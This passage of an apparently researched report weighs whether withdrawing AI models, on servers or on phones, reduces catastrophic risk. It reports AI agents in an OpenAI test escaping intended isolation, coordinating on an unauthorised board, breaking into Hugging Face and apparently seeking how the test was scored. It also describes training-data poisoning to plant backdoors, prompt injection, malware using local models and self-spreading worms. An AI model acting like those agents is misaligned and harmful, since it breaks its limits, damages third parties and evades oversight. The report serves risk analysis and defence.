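This is good evidence that server models are easy to withdraw. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, yet the company could disable it without their cooperation or having to find copies on their machines. No company could count on doing this with an on-device model.

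The episode is weaker evidence that withdrawing Fable 5 made anyone safer. Anthropic tested other models on the flaws in the Amazon report and found that several less capable ones could also identify them. Every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. These included Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, and Kimi K2.7, a model from another developer that the order did not cover. If Anthropic's results are right, an attacker who lost Fable 5 lost almost nothing for this task, and the suspension did not meet the condition that no equal substitute be available.

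Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in that conclusion. It also said that Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, so suspending it did remove an ability that people could not get elsewhere. But the people who lost it were partners Anthropic had chosen because it trusted them.

Deciding to withdraw Fable 5 was harder than shutting it down. Anthropic complied with the government's order but called it a misunderstanding, and Bove cites a Politico report that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw the model voluntarily. A company that loses revenue and angers customers whenever it stops a model will want convincing evidence first. The order was also much broader than the problem, since it led to every user being suspended because of a single technique.

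Anthropic eventually dealt with that technique by limiting use. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, and reported that this blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases. Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic could train it because it had the researchers' report and knew what to look for. Apple could add a similar filter to Private Cloud Compute if someone sent it such a report, but it would be less likely to discover the technique in its own records.

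### Damage before anyone stops the model

A month later, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and did damage before OpenAI knew what they were doing. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. It then moved to contain them.

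METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be to find out how the test was scored.

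OpenAI was running the models itself and could have stopped them at any moment, but it didn't find out that it needed to until a week after the attack had ended. The breach was not a catastrophe in the sense used here, but a week's delay would be far too long if agents were attacking a power grid. A company that keeps a model on its servers can stop the running copies, but it may not know to do so in time.

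Privacy protections don't explain the delay, since these were OpenAI's own tests, not customers' private conversations. An operator that has promised not to read requests would have a harder time identifying such agents. But once OpenAI had identified the agents, it could contain them. If 1,200 agents had been running on strangers' laptops, OpenAI would still have needed a way to contain them after identifying them.

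### Agents that change models

An agent's software can run on the user's computer while the model runs on a server. If the company stops the model, that software keeps its plan, its notes and any passwords it has stolen. As Nguyen pointed out, it can then send its next request to another company's model. Malicious programs that the agent has planted in a victim's network will also keep running, because they don't need the model.

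Switching models still makes an attack harder if the replacement is worse. For an agent that cannot correct its mistakes, replacing a model that gets 99 percent of steps right with one that gets 98 percent right cuts the success rate on a 50-step task from about 61 percent to 36 percent. Withdrawing the best model could therefore hinder a long attack even when rival models are nearly as good.

The benefit is greatest when one company is clearly ahead and disappears when several have equally capable models. During the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic's other models and those of its competitors remained available. To stop an agent that can use any of them, governments or companies would have to cut off access to every suitable model, including open-weight models running on servers that their developers don't control.

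### Distillation from server to device

A developer could move some of a server model's abilities onto phones through distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. The developer may train on the larger model's answers and also on the probabilities it assigned to each possible next word, which carry more information than the chosen word alone. Once the smaller model is on people's devices, shutting down the larger one doesn't remove the abilities the smaller one gained.

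It is unclear whether Apple has done this with Google's Gemini. ABI Research, a technology analyst firm, describes Apple's new models as distilling Gemini's knowledge into smaller models. Apple was vaguer in its June announcement, saying that it had worked with Google to "leverage the technologies behind its Gemini family of models", which could refer to training methods, software, model outputs or the weights themselves.

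Apple doesn't mention distillation in its description of how it trained the models. It lists synthetic data (text or images generated by software) among the training materials but doesn't say which software generated it. Apple does disclose that all its new models, on devices and on servers, "shared a common initial foundation" before it specialised them, so it didn't train its phone and server models entirely separately.

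This doesn't imply that AFM 3 Core can do what AFM 3 Cloud Pro can. A small model can store less knowledge than a large one, however good its teacher, and it learns best what its training examples cover. If Apple used a larger model to teach its phone model to summarise messages, the phone model would mainly have become better at that task. The danger is greater when a developer deliberately distils hacking or laboratory skills, or distils such a broad range of abilities that these skills are included.

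Competitors and criminals can also distil a model by buying access to it and saving its answers. The company that runs it can try to stop them by limiting requests and looking for accounts that collect answers systematically. A sealed system still allows these limits but makes such accounts harder to recognise. Stopping the model later would prevent further collection but would not recover the answers people had already saved.

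### A boundary set by cost and hardware

Sending hard tasks to the cloud can keep dangerous abilities under a company's control only as long as the company keeps those abilities on its servers. Neither Apple nor Google appears to have promised to do so. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute for requests that its on-device models could not handle, and Yagnik gives the same reason for Google's system. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), an independent review by a security firm, likewise observed that the large language models Apple wanted to use were impractical to run on battery-powered devices.

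A safety rule is unlikely to have determined which tasks a Mac sends to Private Cloud Compute. Dittmar and colleagues found that these tasks included making a list, making a table and suggesting a reply to an email. The Mac generated images itself, although fake images can do more harm than a table.

Apple has since moved some image generation and editing to the cloud, again for reasons of quality. Its 2026 models include one that does this work on its servers. For now, the growing demands of agents are moving more work to the cloud too.

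But Apple has reasons to move work back to the device when it can. It offers Private Cloud Compute for free but has to pay for the servers. It also regards on-device processing as the cornerstone of privacy, and a local model works without a connection. If a phone could run an agent as capable as AFM 3 Cloud Pro, these reasons would all favour putting it there. Apple could then no longer stop the model centrally, and would have to try to reach millions of copies to withdraw it.

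## Would withdrawal stop someone determined to misuse a model?

Withdrawal would almost certainly not stop a determined person today. They need only one working copy, and no company can be sure of reaching every copy of a model it has put on people's devices. Even if Apple or Google erased every copy of its model, that person could download an open-weight model of similar or greater ability the same day.

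### One copy is enough

Suppose a small group wants help making a biological weapon and a phone model could provide it, although the evidence on small models suggests otherwise. The group could ask one copy all its questions. If 140 million devices held Gemini Nano and Google erased it from 99.99 percent of them, 14,000 copies would remain, and the group would only have to keep its own copy from being erased.

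Withdrawal also has to come before the model gives the crucial answer. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, distinguish containing an incident from fixing its cause. They imagine a user who designs a dangerous pathogen with a model's help. If the company catches him early, closing his account may be enough. If he has already circulated the design widely, containment has failed, and restricting the model can only prevent later cases. With an offline model, the company would probably learn of the design too late.

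A surviving copy may even become more useful over time. O'Brien and colleagues note that researchers keep finding ways to get more from existing models, for example by connecting them to tools or writing prompts automatically. Retraining can also add skills, often with little data. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, a guide for app developers, suggests 100 to 1,000 examples to teach its 2025 on-device model a basic task and at least 5,000 for a complex one. A company can respond to such improvements by restricting a model on its servers, but it can't restrict a copy on a stranger's computer.

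### Copies that withdrawal cannot reach

A company can delete a model remotely only if its instruction reaches software on the device. A laptop that stays offline never receives the instruction and can keep running the model. Replacing the model with a safer version also requires a connection because, according to Google, every update is a complete new download.

Copied weights cannot be withdrawn even when the original device is online, and someone may have made the copy months before anyone suspected that the model was dangerous.

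People have extracted the weights of on-device models from shipped products. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 peer-reviewed works published between 2019 and 2025. About a quarter of the papers on attacks dealt with theft of intellectual property, which includes the models themselves. Developers can make theft harder by isolating a model in protected software or hardware, but according to the review, numerous studies have demonstrated ways around such protections.

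Someone has uploaded a file to Hugging Face titled *gemini nano extracted from chrome* and reported that it loads in other software. The title doesn't prove where the file came from, but it is plausible that the file is Gemini Nano.

Weights in a guarded data centre are much less exposed than weights on users' devices. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of closed models' weights as of December 2025.

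Apple deliberately gave some outsiders the files of its 2025 on-device model, as part of a toolkit that let app developers teach the model new skills. Members of its developer programme who accepted the terms could run the model on their own Macs or on Linux machines, which Apple does not manage. Apple has since removed two early versions of the toolkit, presumably because a newer one replaced them. This ended new downloads of those versions but did not erase developers' existing copies. A reply in the forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* confirmed that Apple no longer supports this kind of training in its 2026 operating systems, so developers can't obtain AFM 3 Core in the same way.

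### Correcting a model after release

O'Brien and colleagues propose five kinds of correction for a model that turns out to be dangerous after release. A company can block particular users, limit how often people use the model, restrict its abilities (by filtering its answers, for example), forbid certain uses, or shut it down. All five assume that the company or a partner still controls access. O'Brien and colleagues therefore exclude open-weight models, because they consider such restrictions largely unenforceable there, and advise developers of frontier models to keep control of access.

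Apple and Google keep part of that control over their on-device models. An update to iOS or Chrome could add a filter, cap the number of requests or close the model to other apps. These restrictions would work on most people's devices, but not on copied weights.

Bengio and colleagues confirm that nobody can recall published weights. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which significantly hinders many casual misusers, but motivated people can still get it if someone has stored it or uploaded it elsewhere. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models has not yet happened, but warns that this is no evidence of safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that prevention will sometimes fail after release, so it also calls for tools to trace harmful models and their actions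 to their origin.

Open-weight models can also weaken the controls on server models. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios, people use a leaked model to write prompts that get past the filters of a stronger server model, which the company then has to take offline. Bengio and colleagues think attackers may be able to use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. A weak model could therefore contribute to a catastrophe by helping someone misuse a strong one.

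### The open twin of Gemini Nano

Google built Gemini Nano 4 from Gemma 4, so a near equivalent of Gemini Nano 4 is already public. In *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview*, Chou and Chang (2026) promise developers that code written for Gemma 4 will automatically work on Gemini Nano 4. They also direct people whose devices lack Google's built-in AI system to an app where they can try Gemma.

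Google also supplies the software needed to run Gemma. *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM* describes an engine that Google offers to outside developers. The engine runs Gemini Nano in Google's own products, and it also runs Gemma. Someone who lost Gemini Nano could therefore still get a closely related model, and the software to run it, from Google.

Google optimises Gemini Nano 4 to run faster and more efficiently on phones than Gemma, and may have trained it further. But speed matters little to an attacker who can leave a computer running overnight, and Gemma is probably more convenient to misuse because anyone is allowed to retrain it. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) reports that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions of open-weight models whose safeguards people have deliberately removed.

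### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, devised a six-step test of how much a model adds to what an attacker already has. They designed it for open-weight models, which they compared with closed models and with older technologies such as web search. It also works for a closed model on a phone if open-weight models are counted among the things the attacker already has. The steps below apply the test to Gemini Nano 4 and the group that wants a biological weapon.

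1. Identify the threat. This means naming the attackers, their resources and the way they would use the model. Here they are a few people with some laboratory training and a good computer, who want advice on planning and on failed experiments without leaving a record of their questions.

2. Establish the risk that exists without the model. The group already has textbooks, scientific papers, web search and Gemma 4. With an unusually powerful desktop, it could also run a much larger open-weight model such as gpt-oss-120b.

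3. List the defences that exist without the model. One is the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which Bengio and colleagues give as an example of a defence against AI-enabled biological risks. The group also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. None of these obstacles depends on which model it uses.

4. Look for evidence that the model adds risk. There appears to be none. Google presents Gemini Nano 4 as an optimised relative of Gemma 4 and has not claimed that it knows more biology. Its margin over Gemma should therefore be close to zero, even if both models turned out to be dangerous.

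5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. Withdrawal could remove only the tiny margin over Gemma, whereas better DNA screening would hinder the group whichever model it used.

6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The result assumes that Google hasn't trained Gemini Nano 4 on dangerous material that Gemma 4 lacks, which outsiders can't check without published tests. It also assumes that the group can install an open-weight model, which seems safe for people capable of growing a pathogen.

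The answer can differ by threat. Kapoor and colleagues assessed two threats. They judged that open-weight models added little risk when attackers used them to find software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the new ones too. For fake nude images, they judged the added risk considerable, because open-weight models let people without expertise make images of a specific person, and many of these models ran on an iPhone or MacBook.

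The judgement about software flaws dates from February 2024, and AI models have become far better at finding flaws since then. This hardly changes the result for Gemini Nano, because as long as Google builds it from Gemma, people without Gemini Nano can also get any improvement that comes from Gemma.

### Apple's models

Apple has not published an open-weight equivalent of AFM 3 Core or AFM 3 Core Advanced, so the fourth step depends on comparisons with open-weight rivals. The available comparisons cover the previous generation of Apple's models. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* reports that Apple's 2025 on-device model matched or surpassed open models of comparable size. According to the news article *Apple Sharpens Its GenAI Profile*, it did better than the open-weight Qwen2.5-VL-3B on questions about images more than half the time and worse 27 percent of the time, which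 is a clear lead but covers only one rival and one everyday skill.

However, an attacker does not have to use a model of the same size. Someone with a well-equipped computer could run Gemma 4 31B, which has ten times as many parameters as AFM 3 Core. AFM 3 Core would add to that person's abilities only if it were better than the larger model at something dangerous, and it almost certainly isn't.

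AFM 3 Core Advanced is much larger, but gpt-oss-20b and the 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 are similar in size and also use only about 4 billion parameters at a time. Apple's larger model probably adds little to what these offer, though the evidence for this is weaker than for Gemini Nano.

### Small margins that add up

Bengio and colleagues point out that if each model is judged by how much risk it adds, a series of releases that are each only slightly more dangerous than the last may all seem acceptable while the total risk grows. Ten releases that each raised the risk by 10 percent would together multiply it by about 2.6.

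This is a good argument for care before release. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which removing harmful material from a model's training data prevented harmful retraining ten times as effectively as defences added afterwards. But the argument does little to support withdrawal, because erasing one on-device model would undo only the small increase it had caused, and the open-weight models behind the rest of the increase would remain.

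Kapoor and colleagues also concede that their test can't account for dangers nobody has foreseen. For that reason, a company might reasonably want to be able to withdraw a model. But if the danger were misuse, the attacker could still keep a copy or find a substitute.

### Unskilled misusers

One could reply that withdrawal is worthwhile even if it doesn't stop everyone. Most people who misuse a model that came with their phone may not be very determined, and the company should at least stop supplying the easiest route. The effect of takedowns on casual misusers supports this. So does Kapoor and colleagues' conclusion that, although nobody can stop general image models from spreading, a crackdown on versions tailored to make fake nude images is feasible and justified.

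How much withdrawal helps depends on the harm. Suppose that 1,000 people misuse the model on their phones, and that 950 of them give up when it disappears. If all 1,000 were committing similar amounts of fraud, withdrawal has prevented 95 percent of it. If one of them is preparing a weapon, withdrawal stops him only if he is among the 950. Someone with the patience to grow and release a pathogen, or to spend months inside a power company's network, will probably install another app rather than give up.

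The reply would be stronger if a phone model could enable an unskilled, impatient person to cause a catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If a phone model had that ability and no open-weight model did, even a modest obstacle could save many lives. But while an equivalent model is available in an ordinary app, getting around a withdrawal takes only a few minutes.

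A company may still be right to stop supplying a model that people are using to do harm, because it shouldn't take part in that harm. But stopping lowers the chance of a catastrophe only if some would-be attackers fail to find another way to attack.

### What would change the verdict

Withdrawal could make a real difference if a company shipped a closed on-device model that was clearly better than every open-weight model at something dangerous, because an attacker who lost access couldn't replace it. The model would have to beat even the largest open-weight models, since an attacker can run those on a bigger machine than a phone. No current on-device model from Apple or Google appears to come close.

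An on-device model seems more likely to lead open-weight models in one narrow skill than in general ability. For example, if a company distilled a frontier model's ability to find software flaws into a small model, the small model might beat much larger open-weight models at that task. Withdrawing it would deny attackers the skill until an open-weight model caught up, which could take less than a year if the recent gap between closed and open models is a guide.

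But such a model would also be unusually attractive to thieves, and the company could lose control of it if even one of them copied the weights. The company would therefore have to discover the danger and withdraw the model before that happened.

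## When would removing millions of copies make a difference?

Removing millions of copies would help most when the danger comes from many machines running the same model. Each copy could be quite weak, and the harm would shrink as copies were removed. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call it a "monoculture" when one or a few models dominate, so that a subtle flaw in them turns up everywhere. They count monoculture among the effects of mass deployment, which developers may fail to predict by studying a model on its own.

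Removing millions of copies could make a difference in three main cases. Malicious software could use the model it finds on each victim's machine, a developer could ship a hidden fault to every device, or an attacker could write one message that misleads every copy. Researchers have demonstrated parts of all three, but nobody appears to have used any of them to cause a catastrophe or anything close to one.

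### The 7 million copies that remain

By Google's count, Gemini Nano was available on 140 million devices in April 2026. Some owners may never have downloaded it, but this example assumes one copy per device. If Google found a serious fault in the model and sent out an update that removed it from 95 percent of devices within a month, 7 million copies would remain.

If the fault harms all owners at the same steady rate, for example by making a scam detector approve fraudulent messages, the harm has fallen by 95 percent. That is a clear success, even though owners are still harmed while the update spreads. If it spreads at an even pace, the first month brings about 16 days' worth of the original harm.

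Removing copies can help even more if the harm spreads from machine to machine, as a computer virus does. Suppose each infected machine infects five others on average, and only machines with the model can be infected. Once 95 percent of machines have lost the model, each infected machine infects only 0.25 others on average, and the outbreak dies out. But if each infected machine originally infected 30 others, it would still infect 1.5 after the removal, and the outbreak would continue.

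The same update fails against a single determined misuser, because he needs only one copy. It would also probably miss at least one would-be attacker if there were many, even if none of them tried to avoid it. With 100 attackers, each with an independent 5 percent chance of being missed, the chance that at least one keeps the model is over 99 percent.

Many of the 7 million remaining devices would be old or rarely online, and some would belong to organisations that delay updates to test them first. If those organisations included hospitals or power companies, the last 5 percent of copies could account for much more than 5 percent of the danger.

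### Malicious software that borrows the victim's model

Intruders often use programs already on a computer, such as its command line, because antivirus software might notice tools they brought with them. Security specialists call this "living off the land". A language model that comes with the browser is one more program intruders can use.

Fleshman and Lucas (2026), in *Living off the Local Model*, tried this with the Gemini Nano model in Chrome. They assumed the intruder had already broken into a laptop. Their short script gave the model instructions and carried out the actions it chose. The model had to read a password from a simulated webcam picture, open an encrypted archive, work out which of five files contained a secret key, and copy that file to a folder for the intruder to collect.

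The model succeeded in 60 percent of trials when given only a general goal, and in 82 percent (41 of 50) when given a numbered plan and a running checklist. Fleshman and Lucas concluded that it was an unreliable planner but could reliably carry out a plan written by a person. The model was also useful for sorting files. In a separate test, it flagged 93 percent of the files that contained passwords or keys, and when the other files were ordinary code, 90 percent of its flags were correct.

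When an intruder uses a server model, the provider can cancel the account and the victim's security staff can notice the network traffic. Using Gemini Nano once it has been downloaded requires no account and creates no such traffic. Defenders can still watch for odd behaviour on the machine, and Windows Defender caught a more elaborate version of the script. Deleting the model might not be enough, because Fleshman and Lucas found that an intruder could make Chrome download it again without the owner's involvement. Google would also have to stop new downloads.

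The experiment used one laptop and a puzzle that its designers knew was solvable. It also started with the laptop already broken into. The model didn't have to get in or spread to another laptop, and a large attack depends on both.

Attackers already use malware that calls language models, but most documented cases rely on models in data centres. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) lists five programs with new AI features and reports that three were observed in real operations. Hackers backed by the Russian government used one of these, PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine. It sent its requests to a model through Hugging Face. Another, QUIETVAULT, stole software developers' access keys and searched for more secrets using AI command-line tools it found on the victim's machine. QUIETVAULT is the closest real case to Fleshman and Lucas's experiment, although such tools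 usually send their requests to a model on a server.

Attackers also look for other people's models to hijack. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026) describes a decoy that the security company Symantec set up to look like an unprotected model. Attackers told it to find targets, steal databases and install cryptocurrency miners, working for up to 100,000 steps without asking permission. They were searching for models on servers that anyone could reach over the internet, and a model on a phone normally can't be reached that way.

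Two other well-known programs were prototypes, or at least nobody saw them attack anyone:

- PromptLock encrypts a victim's files and uses a local model to write its scripts. ESET (2025), a security company, announced it as the first AI-powered ransomware. According to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*, it was in fact a proof of concept by the university's own researchers. SecurityWeek noted that its model, gpt-oss-20b, needs more resources than typical computers have.
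- CLOSEDQUORUM asks four commercial server models to vote on its next step. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) reports that the copy that Cisco's researchers examined contained only placeholder keys for those models, so they never watched it work against a real target.

In November 2026, ITPro's *Infostealer uses LLMs to compile dossiers on victims* reported on another program that uses commercial models over the network and ranks its victims by wealth. Attackers seem content with server models for now, presumably because these are better and a stolen key costs them nothing. If providers become stricter, local models will look more attractive to attackers.

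To cause a catastrophe, malicious software of this kind would probably have to spread by itself, as a worm does. Worms have already done damage on that scale without AI. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) notes that NotPetya caused over $10 billion in damage in 2017, more than ten times SB 53's threshold. WannaCry, also in 2017, encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service.

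Those worms could exploit only the weaknesses they were programmed to exploit. Guan and colleagues built a worm that uses an open-weight language model to work out a new attack for each machine. In 15 week-long runs on an isolated network of 33 machines, it gained elevated access to an average of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. It also used published warnings to exploit three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended.

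The researchers had deliberately given the machines known weaknesses, so a well-maintained network would have been harder to infect. The Hacker News (2026) reports that only five of the 33 machines had graphics processors, and that in the main runs the worm used a shared pool of processors in place of the ones it would have captured. In a separate test, the worm set up its model on a captured machine in 68.8 percent of attempts. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the ordinary defences of patching machines, isolating infected ones and dividing up the network still interrupt the worm's spread.

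This worm carries its own model, so deleting Gemini Nano from every laptop wouldn't slow it. A worm that relied on the installed copies of Gemini Nano could run on machines without a powerful graphics processor and wouldn't have to carry gigabytes of weights. Nobody appears to have built one, and Gemini Nano looks poorly suited to it. The model plans badly, and in Fleshman and Lucas's tests a session could hold only 9,216 tokens, much less than a long intrusion would need.

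If someone built such a worm, withdrawal could in principle stop the outbreak, as in the example of the five infections. But it would have to be much faster than an update that reaches 95 percent of machines in a month. At an even pace, that update would reach less than a tenth of machines in three days, and WannaCry did its damage within days. Withdrawal would work best if Google acted on a researcher's warning before anyone released the worm, but even then the worm's author could have the worm carry its own model instead.

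### A fault or trigger in every copy

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears, such as an unusual phrase. Someone can plant one by slipping documents into the model's training text, which researchers call poisoning. Every copy of an on-device model has the same weights, so every copy would have the same backdoor.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption that an attacker must control a fixed share of a model's training text to poison it. That assumption had made poisoning seem impractical as models grew. Most of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic or the Alan Turing Institute.

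The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in sizes of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so larger models got more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text, each consisting of a normal passage, a trigger and then gibberish. They wanted the models to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

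A hundred documents were too few for the attack to work, but 250 were enough at every model size. The largest model was just as vulnerable as the smallest, though it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of its training text. If the attack had required 0.1 percent, the figure in some earlier work, the attacker would have had to plant about 600 times as much text.

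The tested range of model sizes covers phone models such as AFM 3 Core. Developers usually train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which might dilute the poison. But when Souly and colleagues doubled the training text for their two smallest model sizes, the attack worked about as well.

The behaviors the researchers managed to plant are the weaker part of the case. Gibberish is a nuisance, and they chose it because it is easy to measure. In a second experiment, they made a model switch from English to German. In a third, they planted something more worrying by poisoning the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The model learned to comply with harmful requests that included the trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. However, getting at the data for this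 stage is far harder for outsiders than publishing web pages.

Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor from web text would survive the safety training that developers normally do afterwards, though further training on clean text gradually weakened the German trigger. They also left open whether 250 documents could plant a complicated behaviour, such as an agent taking harmful actions in particular circumstances.

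At least one attacker has hidden triggers in local model files outside the laboratory, though on a small scale. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned about 3.3 million public model repositories and found five malicious ones, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a program for controlling Windows computers in the model files. He later changed the template that formats each conversation so that the model would print the command to unpack the program. This didn't require poisoning the training data, and the files came from strangers on a public site. No comparable case seems to have been reported in a model that Apple or Google shipped.

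The harm a backdoor could do depends on what the model can control. If a trigger made every phone's summariser produce nonsense, owners would be annoyed and turn it off. But if tens of millions of phones ran an agent that could make calls, send payments and change settings, a trigger that activated the backdoor in all of them within the same hour could overwhelm essential services. This is conjecture, since today's on-device models have few such powers and nobody has shown that a complicated backdoor would survive in one. An accidental fault could have similar effects but would be less likely to affect every phone at the worst moment.

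Withdrawal is most useful in this case because the owners are innocent and have no reason to keep the faulty model or look for a replacement with the same fault. Removing 95 percent of copies removes most of the danger, even though 7 million remain.

The fault is hard to find in time. A backdoor has no visible effect until someone uses the trigger, and ordinary testing is unlikely to include the right phrase. Withdrawal can prevent nearly all the harm if researchers find the backdoor before anyone uses the trigger, but an update that takes a month will come too late if people learn of the backdoor only when their phones start to malfunction.

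A company also has to choose a faulty model's replacement carefully, because the replacement may have the same fault. If a backdoor in Gemini Nano 4 came from Gemma's training text, Gemma would have it too. If a fault came from the foundation that Apple's on-device and server models share, sending every request to the server might not get rid of it, although Apple could repair the server model in one place.

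### One message that misleads every copy

An attacker can mislead a model without tampering with it. In a prompt injection, he hides instructions in an email, web page or post, and a model reading it for its owner follows them. With an on-device model, he can test wordings on his own phone, where the company doesn't see his failed attempts, until one works, then send it to everyone who has the same model. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026) describes researchers rehearsing attacks this way. They extracted models from Apple's system software, including text-message filters, and made about 82,000 test calls with altered inputs.

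There is good evidence that one attack wording can work widely. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analyses the entries to a public competition, in which one group of 63 nearly identical attacks produced 21 of the 41 forbidden behaviours across nine different models. An attack that works on different models should work even better on identical copies, though the model's context, such as the owner's earlier messages, differs from phone to phone.

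Agents that operate a phone are vulnerable too. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested five agents that work by looking at the screen, using misleading content planted in the kind of posts and reviews that users write. The attacks succeeded 23 to 30 percent of the time. At least one of the agents used a server model, so the result is about agents in general and is weak evidence about Gemini Nano.

Crude attacks can fail completely. *FlipJev* (2026) tested five common injections, such as telling the model to ignore its previous instructions, on models that sort documents into categories. None of the 1,620 combinations of document and injection changed the model's decision. An attacker would therefore need some skill or patience, but only once.

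A message could also spread by itself. IBM's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems* describes an early experiment with text that tricks a model into producing more malicious instructions, which it then follows. *AgentWorm* (2026), also a research demonstration, goes further, with a message that gets an agent to change its own settings and then pass the message on to other agents.

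Suppose a message arrives on 10 million phones whose agents can make payments. If it misleads a quarter of the agents and each affected owner loses $400, the total loss is $1 billion, enough to reach the threshold for a catastrophe. The success rate is close to the one *MIRAGE* reports, but the other figures are invented. Banks would probably notice millions of unusual payments to the same accounts, and agents that asked their owners before paying would stop most of them. Large numbers of deaths are harder to imagine unless people come to rely on such agents for medical or emergency decisions.

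Withdrawing the model would stop a message like this from doing further harm, but an email or messaging company could block the message on its servers long before an update had reached most devices. Speed would matter, because the message might reach every phone in minutes. Withdrawal would be more useful if attackers kept finding new wordings faster than anyone could block them. The model's developer could then disable it until it had trained one that better resisted such messages.

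### What the removal itself can break

A company that can delete software from millions of machines can also damage those machines by mistake. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a routine update with information about new malicious software. Windows machines then began to crash, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike update snafu affected 8.5 million Windows devices*. The outage disrupted airlines, police departments, banks, hospitals and emergency call centres, among others, according to Nadeau's *Recent CrowdStrike outage*.

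Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that CrowdStrike's update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. It attributed the broad economic and social effects to the software's use by businesses that run critical services. Sending another update wasn't enough to repair the damage. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*, staff had to apply the fix to each computer by hand unless their organisation could automate it.

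Deleting a model is less hazardous than updating CrowdStrike's security software, which runs deep inside Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. A model is a large file that other programs read, and Chrome already deletes its copies routinely. But an operating system update written in a hurry could contain other mistakes, and 140 million devices is about 16 times as many as CrowdStrike's update affected.

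Someone who took control of the update system could deliberately do worse, for example by replacing a sound model with a poisoned one on every device. This is a strong objection to building a new remote-control system just to withdraw models, but a weaker one to using the systems Apple and Google already have. Anyone who took control of those could install almost anything, whether or not the companies also used them to delete models.

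The faster a company removes a model, the less time it has to catch mistakes in the removal. Companies can limit the damage from a bad update by sending it to a few devices first. If Google tried a removal on 1 percent of its 140 million devices and waited a day, a mistake would affect only 1.4 million. A day's wait hardly matters for a fault that does slow, steady harm, but it could be disastrous during a worm outbreak.

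Removing a model also disables features people use. Fleshman and Lucas note that when an employer's policy deletes Chrome's model, the browser's on-device features stop working. On a phone, people might lose scam warnings, or dictation if they can't type. If Google withdrew a model over a suspected backdoor that turned out not to exist, users would be more vulnerable to fraud until the warnings came back.

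A company can often avoid much of this loss by removing less. It could go back to an earlier version of the model, if that version doesn't have the same fault. If the danger came from an agent's access to payments and calls, the company could cut off that access and leave dictation and scam warnings working.

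## How quickly do frontier abilities reach hardware that people own?

According to the best published estimate, from August 2025, models that run on a single gaming graphics card match the most advanced models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Scores from 2026 suggest a lag of about a year or slightly more. Models that run on phones are probably one and a half to two and a half years behind the frontier. These figures come from tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. Nobody appears to have measured how long dangerous abilities take to reach either kind of device.

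### Epoch's estimate for one graphics card

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, compared the best models available anywhere with the best open-weight models that fit on one Nvidia gaming card.

Epoch first worked out how large a model would fit in a consumer graphics card's memory. When stored at roughly 4 bits each, the model's parameters take about 0.54 bytes apiece. A conversation of 8,000 tokens needs about 7 gigabytes more, and supporting software about 2. Nvidia's RTX 4090, which has 24 gigabytes, can therefore hold a model of about 27 billion parameters. The newer RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes and cost under $2,500 at the time, can hold one of about 40 billion.

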